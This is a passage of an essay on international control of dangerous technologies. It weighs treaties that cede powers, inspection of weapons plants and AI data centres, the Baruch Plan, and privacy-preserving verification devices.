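Governments would not adopt the emergency platform, even though it would have required less of them than most treaties do. This is a reason not to be too optimistic about international planning. Agreements about a single danger may be easier to reach, because a government can see what it is accepting.

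### A stronger plan that needs ceded powers

A stronger plan would give international bodies powers that a government could not withdraw when they became inconvenient. Inspectors could enter weapons plants, high-risk laboratories and large data centres at short notice. The bodies could limit stocks of dangerous materials and the largest AI training runs, and impose penalties that no single country could veto. Some researchers still find the American plan of 1946 a useful model, and Hatz cites work that revives Acheson and Lilienthal's idea of international control for emerging technologies.

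Only a plan of this kind could do much about dangers that a few powerful states create and want to keep. It also raises Caplan's fear that a world authority could become a tyranny. That is a good reason to give each body one narrow task and let countries leave.

The realist objection is much stronger here. Barrett (1999) points out that states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all. A great power that gives up a decisive weapon has to trust that its rivals have done the same, and if they cheat, it may be unable to recover. Nobody can punish a great power without risking the war that the plan is meant to prevent. There is no clear precedent for a great power handing a decisive military technology to a body whose decisions it could not block.

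The limits on what states will accept can change. Stalin's government regarded foreign inspectors as a threat to its survival, but in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases. This was partly because both countries by then had enough weapons that neither could expect to disarm the other with a surprise attack, so inspections revealed less that an enemy could use. An agreement may likewise become possible when rivals are close to equal, or when an accident frightens both of them.

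The earlier cases also suggest how to design a treaty. Each stage should demand about equal sacrifices from both sides, unlike those in the Baruch Plan. Trade rules can make it expensive to stay outside, and a shared fund can pay countries that lose by joining. These methods work on countries that are reluctant because of money, but they would do much less to persuade a government that thinks the treaty would make it lose a war.

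Making inspection less intrusive is probably the most useful preparation. A device that could confirm a warhead is real without revealing its design, or check a data centre for forbidden AI training without exposing its owner's secrets, would reduce the conflict between reassuring other states and protecting one's own security, which defeated the Baruch Plan. Governments can develop and test such devices without giving up any powers.

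They could also draft an agreement before they need it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy after a shock, but that support may quickly fade. In 1946, Lilienthal's group had about two months to write its plan, which relied partly on a form of uranium that does not exist, one that could fuel a reactor but never a bomb.
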